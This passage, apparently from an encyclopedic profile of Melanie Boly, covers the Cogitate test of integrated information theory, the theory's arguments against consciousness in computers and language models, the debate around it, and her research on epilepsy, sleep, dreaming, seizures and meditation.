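The first results came out in June 2023 at an event in New York attended by more than 800 people. Boly explained IIT on stage and, according to The New York Times (2023), concluded that "the results confirm the predictions of I.I.T." Dehaene was also "quite happy" with them. Melloni compared herself to a child of divorced parents who loves them both. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said the experiment showed that neither theory was sufficient yet.

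Seth's verdict fits the published data best. Boly suggested that the missing synchronisation might be due to limited sampling, which was reasonable because one analysis of early visual cortex used electrodes from only four patients. But MEG, which does not depend on where surgeons place electrodes, did not show the predicted gamma synchronisation either. Dehaene explained the missing second burst by saying that people's minds had wandered from the picture before it disappeared.

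Boly also told the audience the results supported the claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The experiment could not establish this, because every participant still had a working prefrontal cortex. A better test would interfere with that region. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness in non-human primates and mice* (2026) describes a plan to do this.

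Cogitate also did not test the calculation of Φ. Dehaene complained about this, and the philosopher Ned Block noted that evidence for a theory based on the back of the brain does not specifically support IIT. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) similarly argues that both theories' predictions concerned neural activity and that deriving them required many additional assumptions.

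Another collaboration, INTREPID, comes closer to testing what is distinctive about IIT. It compares the theory with predictive-processing accounts, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Boly was third of ten authors on the 2024 version of its plan. One experiment involves people with blind spots caused by damage to the primary visual cortex. If connections shape experience even where activity stays the same, these people should perceive space as contracted. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) said results were expected soon, but Barrett and colleagues included none in their April 2026 survey of the evidence for IIT.

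### Computers that act without experiencing

Tononi and Boly reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by how it responds to inputs, produces behaviour and affects other mental states. Many arguments for conscious machines rely on this view, which implies that a machine that did everything a conscious person does would be conscious too. Tononi and Boly hold instead that an experience is a structure, and that systems with different structures can perform the same function. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of three small networks that count coins identically. Two of them have the same φₛ but completely different cause-effect structures.

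Tononi and Boly's argument about computers relies on a 2024 study by Graham Findlay, Tononi and others, which Boly did not co-author. Findlay and his colleagues modelled a simple von Neumann computer, the standard type, which keeps its program in memory and carries out instructions in sequence. They programmed it to simulate an even simpler network of logic gates and applied IIT's calculations to both. The computer reproduced the network's function but not its cause-effect structure. It broke up into many small modules with trivial values of Φ, and these stayed largely the same whichever network it simulated. The same reasoning applies to computers of any size.

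Hardware therefore matters more than software in IIT. A new program changes what the components do but does not rewire them, so under the theory even a perfect simulation of a human brain would lack the brain's experience.

Tononi and Boly accept that a machine made of non-organic parts could be conscious if its physical organisation met the theory's requirements. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

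They give two reasons for denying that large language models are conscious. A typical model passes information in one direction, which makes its φₛ zero, and its artificial neurons are only simulated on a computer. The first reason is debatable, since a language model feeds each word it produces back into itself before choosing the next, but the second would still apply.

Intelligent behaviour is therefore poor evidence of consciousness on this account. A self-driving car can recognise a road without seeing it the way a person does. Consciousness can also occur without intelligent behaviour, as when people have vivid dreams while unable to reflect or act. Tononi and Boly speculate that lab-grown brain tissue resembling the back of the cortex could be highly conscious without doing anything intelligent.

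Boly has endorsed these views as a co-author of the 2025 overview, whose corresponding author is Tononi, and of the IIT 4.0 paper, which argues that computers might emulate any human function "without experiencing anything". Her own remarks at the New York event were about the brain experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the argument about machines came from her.

### Objections and replies

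A functionalist can ask what evidence would show that a machine with human behaviour lacked experience. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) made this objection precise with their "unfolding argument". For any network with feedback loops, it is possible to build one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, including the same answers to every question. According to IIT, only the first network is conscious. Doerig and his colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or untestable.

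Tononi and Boly reply that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, because it defines consciousness by behaviour. They instead propose to validate the theory in people, who know their own experience, and then extend it to other systems. This approach is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the objection. Scientists learn about other people's experiences mainly through their reports, and a report is behaviour. If a machine gave the same reports, researchers would have to rely on the theory to dismiss them.

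Another difficulty is that IIT's formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present one. Barrett and colleagues argue that brain activity also depends on its earlier history, at least at the scales researchers normally model, so Φ has no definite value for a brain. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks. The perturbational complexity index is a useful stand-in for Φ but not an approximation to it, because nobody knows how much the two might differ. The problem also weakens the case against conscious computers, because the result about von Neumann machines applies to an idealised model, and extending it to real chips requires a version of the theory that works for real physical systems.

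The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates could have an enormous Φ, which he considered absurd. Tononi and Boly accept his calculation but disagree that the result is absurd, and point out that the back of the cortex is largely grid-like. Barrett and colleagues suggest a milder reading, in which an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, however high its Φ.

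The dispute became much more hostile in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Lau signed it, as did Adrian Owen, Boly's former collaborator on the tennis task. The signatories objected to news coverage of Cogitate that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiment had not tested its central claims. Critics also objected that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists throughout nature.

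The complaint about the coverage was fair, but "pseudoscience" was the wrong word, because the theory's supporters had agreed in advance to predictions that could fail and then co-authored the paper reporting that one of them had failed. According to Nautilus, Seth and the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín considered the charge unwarranted, though they also criticised the defence. Boly co-wrote that defence, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 and described the dispute as a clash of two paradigms.

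Tononi and Boly answer the charge of panpsychism by arguing that stones, trees and planets are mere collections of tiny complexes, or have negligible Φ, and so are not conscious in any meaningful way. Barrett and colleagues think the theory does imply a form of panpsychism, in which all matter belongs to some conscious system, however minimal, but they don't think this conflicts with empirical science. They are more concerned about the theory's mathematics and are agnostic about whether anyone can fix it.

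## Epilepsy, sleep and her present post

Alongside her work on IIT, Boly treats people with epilepsy and studies their sleep and seizures. She has a joint appointment in neurology and psychiatry at Wisconsin. She spends 75 per cent of her time on research and 25 per cent on clinical work, according to her biography for the June 2025 meeting of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM, *Melanie Boly, PhD*). She is an epileptologist, a neurologist who specialises in epilepsy. She uses a patient's history, an examination and tests to work out the type and cause of the seizures, then plans treatment with drugs or changes in lifestyle.

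UW Health now lists her as an associate professor. The 2025 biography called her an assistant professor, which suggests she was promoted recently. The Center for Sleep and Consciousness page still used the old title in June 2026, but it was probably out of date, since its publication counts were lower than those in the 2025 biography.

### Sleep in people with epilepsy

In focal epilepsy, seizures start in one part of the brain. Drugs fail to control them in 30 to 40 per cent of patients. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin, but first they have to find it, often by placing electrodes inside the skull. In much of her epilepsy research, Boly looks for signs of that tissue in the EEG of sleeping patients.

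The reasoning comes from another of Tononi's theories, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that connections between neurons grow stronger overall during waking and weaker during sleep. Slow waves (1 to 4 cycles per second) appear in deep sleep when groups of neurons alternate together between firing and silence. Stronger connections make these waves larger and steeper, so the waves normally shrink over the night. In animals, seizures and interictal spikes (brief abnormal discharges between seizures) also strengthen connections. If the same happens in people, epilepsy should change their slow waves.

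Boly, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Altered sleep homeostasis correlates with cognitive impairment in patients with focal epilepsy*, comparing 15 patients with 15 healthy people. The two groups had the same average age, 43, and drugs had not controlled the patients' seizures, according to an earlier conference abstract, *Global and local sleep homeostasis in patients with focal epilepsy* (Boly, Jones and colleagues, 2016). Everyone slept for a night wearing 256 electrodes.

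The patients had stronger slow waves across much of the scalp, especially after many generalised seizures, which involve both hemispheres, in the previous three to five days. Slow waves were also stronger over each patient's seizure focus, especially in those with more spikes in the last hour before sleep. In patients with many spikes during sleep, the slow waves lost less of their steepness overnight, and this smaller loss predicted poorer daytime learning. Patients also had stronger sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity, and those with the strongest spindles tended to have lower IQ scores.

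Boly and her co-authors suggested that spikes may harm patients even without a seizure. A correlation in 15 people cannot establish that, because more severe disease could cause both the spikes and the poor learning. The comparison with healthy people is also limited, because the patients slept in a hospital monitoring unit and the healthy people in a sleep laboratory, and epilepsy drugs can alter sleep.

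Ciliento, Sevak and colleagues (2026), with Boly as last author, used the same design in *Abnormal local markers of sleep homeostasis in patients with focal epilepsy*. Their larger sample of 39 patients and 48 healthy people makes chance a less likely explanation but does not solve the other problems. Patients had 37 per cent more slow-wave power than healthy people over the left temporal area and 36 per cent more over the right. By the end of the night, the patients' slow waves were about as strong as those of healthy people at the beginning.

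They also tried to identify individual patients from the most abnormal spot on a map of each person's theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second). This measure would rate a random patient as more abnormal than a random healthy person 84 per cent of the time. That is promising, but doctors rarely need to tell people with epilepsy from healthy people. The harder cases are people with other kinds of attack, such as fainting, and people whose epilepsy has only just begun.

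Comparing regions within the same brain avoids differences between people in sleeping conditions and medication. Sevak, Scott and colleagues (2025) did this in *Direct intracranial EEG evidence for a local breakdown in normal sleep homeostasis*, a preprint with Boly again as last author. They used overnight recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 16 patients at Columbia University. Slow waves were stronger where seizures began than in the surrounding two centimetres or further away. Overnight, the waves weakened by 27 per cent where seizures began, compared with 36 per cent in distant regions.

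This is better evidence that connections in the seizure focus weaken less than normal overnight. It does not show whether this reduced weakening sustains the seizures or results from them. Sevak and colleagues propose drugs or brain stimulation to restore normal sleep in the affected tissue, and a trial of such a treatment would help answer this.

The comparison matches the first aim of a career award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that Boly held from December 2020 to November 2025. According to NIH RePORTER's *electroencephalography and single-unit recordings*, the second aim was to find out whether individual neurons at the seizure focus fire faster and more synchronously during sleep.

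### Dreaming and the back of the cortex

Sleep also lets researchers compare consciousness with its absence, because people sometimes report a dream on waking and sometimes report nothing. Siclari, Baird and colleagues used this contrast in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017). Boly, the seventh of nine authors, helped design the experiments but did not run them or analyse the data.

The researchers woke 32 people a total of 233 times, and seven people trained in dream reporting another 815 times. They recorded the sleepers' EEG with 256 electrodes. At each awakening, they asked whether the person had been dreaming, had been dreaming but could not recall the content, or had experienced nothing.

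Before reports of dreams, slow activity was weaker in a region at the back of the cortex, which the researchers called the posterior "hot zone". This held in both REM and non-REM sleep, and also when people knew they had dreamt but could not remember what about, so memory for the content cannot explain it. In a third experiment, a program monitored the region in seven other people during non-REM sleep and triggered an alarm when the signal crossed a threshold. It correctly predicted a dream 33 times out of 36, and no experience 21 times out of 26.

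The study supports Boly's case for the back of the cortex, but it also linked the front to dreaming. In REM sleep, fast activity in frontal and temporal regions was higher when people dreamt, and frontal activity was higher when the dream was more like thinking than perceiving. In The Scientist's *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold accepted that the hot zone was "involved in the process" but thought one of the co-authors went too far in saying that it alone supports consciousness.

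Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a 2020 commentary, cites several partial replications, but also a study by Wong and colleagues that used the same method with blinded analysis and found no difference. *A dream EEG and mentation database*, a 2025 paper, cites further studies linking dreams to reduced slow activity, but says that the search for a consistent marker continues.

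Scalp electrodes give only indirect evidence of where activity arises, so Boly planned to repeat the comparison with electrodes inside the skull. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project from January 2023 to December 2025. She aimed to collect reports from 250 awakenings in 20 epilepsy patients, who would each spend six to ten nights in hospital as part of their treatment. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, an editorial in *Aperture Neuro*, Boly (2026) lists the award among her funding but reports no results from it.

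### Losing consciousness while neurons fire more

People can lose consciousness during a seizure even though their neurons fire more, and over a wider area when the seizure is severe. Seizures are therefore a useful test of the idea that people lose consciousness because their neurons fire too little. Deep sleep might suggest that idea, because neurons in the cortex repeatedly stop firing during it.

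In *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness in focal impaired awareness versus tonic-clonic seizures* (2023), Juan, Górska and colleagues, with Boly as last author, compared two kinds of seizure. Focal impaired awareness seizures stay in part of the brain but impair awareness. The tonic-clonic seizures studied start in one place and spread to both hemispheres, and the body stiffens and jerks. The researchers analysed 129 focal impaired awareness seizures and 50 tonic-clonic seizures in 41 patients, who had a total of 3,386 electrodes inside their skulls.

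Earlier work had linked loss of consciousness in the more limited seizures to slow waves like those of sleep. But the researchers found that when patients lost consciousness before a seizure spread, slow waves decreased, and very fast activity increased in the temporal cortex and at the back of the brain. After the spread, slow waves increased at the back, but fast activity rose across the whole brain. In three seizures, tiny electrodes recorded the firing of nearby neurons, which stayed high even far from where the seizure started.

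Unconsciousness therefore does not require a quiet cortex. This fits IIT, in which consciousness depends on how neurons affect one another rather than on how much they fire. But other theories can also distinguish organised from disordered activity, and Juan and colleagues did not measure integration.

A second difficulty is that someone who stops responding during a seizure may still be having an experience. Doctors often consider experience and responsiveness together. According to *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025*, the current definition of consciousness in seizures includes both awareness and responsiveness. Boly leads a three-year project to separate them, described in Tiny Blue Dot's *Establish Which Brain Regions Constitute the Physical Substrate of Consciousness*.

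Gorska, Kozma and colleagues (2022) presented early results in *Neural Signatures of Unresponsiveness vs Unconsciousness During Epileptic Seizures*. They scored how patients responded during a seizure and, within half an hour of its end, gave them a questionnaire about what they had experienced. Slow waves in the frontal lobe increased when patients stopped responding, whether or not they had been conscious. Slow waves in the temporal and parietal lobes increased when patients reported no experience.

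Boly's view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only 15 reports by seven patients, and a seizure can erase the memory of an experience. Later data also complicate the pattern. *Different Signatures of Loss of Consciousness During Focal Seizures and Natural Sleep* (Gorska-Klimowska, Grobbelaar and colleagues, 2024) compared 57 focal seizures with natural sleep in 18 patients. Slow waves where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet increased in seizures that impaired awareness, much as they did in deep sleep. But they also increased in seizures that left patients aware, so an increase there cannot be enough to abolish consciousness.

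### Meditation and a quiet brain

In her meditation research, Boly looks for the reverse case, a vivid experience with little brain activity. Some advanced meditators describe a state of "pure presence", in which they are intensely aware but have no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. Boly hypothesizes that during this state, most neurons in the part of the brain that supports consciousness are silent or firing at a low background rate. This is possible in IIT because a neuron that could fire but does not can still contribute to the cause-effect structure.

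Boly, Smith, Vigueras Borrego, Pozuelos and others released the preprint *Neural correlates of pure presence* in April 2024. According to Tiny Blue Dot's *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, the researchers recorded experienced Zen and Vajrayana Buddhist meditators with 256 electrodes during closed retreats. They compared pure presence with mind-wandering, active thinking, watching a film, imagining the film again, another form of meditation, and having the eyes open or closed. Gamma activity was lower in pure presence than in the other conditions, most consistently at the back of the head.

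The meditators could report the state only afterwards, so the timing depended on their memory. Scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity in the gamma range, so deep relaxation might explain part of the decrease. Even a real fall in the brain's gamma activity would not show that most of the relevant neurons were silent. Researchers would need to record from the neurons themselves to show that.

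### Grants and standing in the field

Boly's awards also cover brain imaging and intensive care. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Boly Lab* lists five:

| Project | Sponsor | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EEG and single-neuron recordings in epilepsy | NIH | December 2020 – November 2025 |
| Accelerating research on consciousness | University of Amsterdam | March 2022 – October 2026 |
| MRI of fluid flow in the brain during waking and sleep | GE Global Research | August 2022 – August 2025 |
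| Loss of consciousness during sleep | Templeton World Charity Foundation | January 2023 – December 2025 |
| Brain complexity and recovery of consciousness in intensive care | Massachusetts General Hospital | August 2024 – May 2025 |

The last of these again involved the kind of patient she had studied in Liège. In her 2026 editorial, Boly says researchers at several centres are now testing the perturbational complexity index at the bedside, including in intensive care. She also lists two further NIH grants and support from the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation and two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H.

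On 25 June 2025 she gave a keynote at the Organization for Human Brain Mapping's annual meeting. Her abstract presented IIT as a way to answer questions about unresponsive patients, newborns, animals and "intelligent computers".

In the editorial, Boly argues that people need to be conscious for most purposeful behaviour, but that they experience far more than they can report or act on. She attributes much of the apparent evidence for complex mental processing without awareness in earlier studies to yes-or-no ratings, which can count a faint glimpse as no experience. When people use a graded scale, she says, those who report seeing nothing perform no better than chance.

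She also proposes a reason why consciousness and behaviour go together. When simulated organisms evolve in complex surroundings with limited energy and wiring, they tend to develop highly integrated networks, because these fit many functions into few units. According to IIT, such networks are also the ones that can support consciousness. The simulations can explain why evolution might favour integration, but the link between integration and consciousness still depends on IIT.

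According to her OHBM biography, Boly has about 200 articles in PubMed and a Google Scholar h-index of 96 as of 2025, which means that 96 of her publications have at least 96 citations each. A paper counts equally toward the h-index of every co-author, and many of her best-known papers have long author lists.
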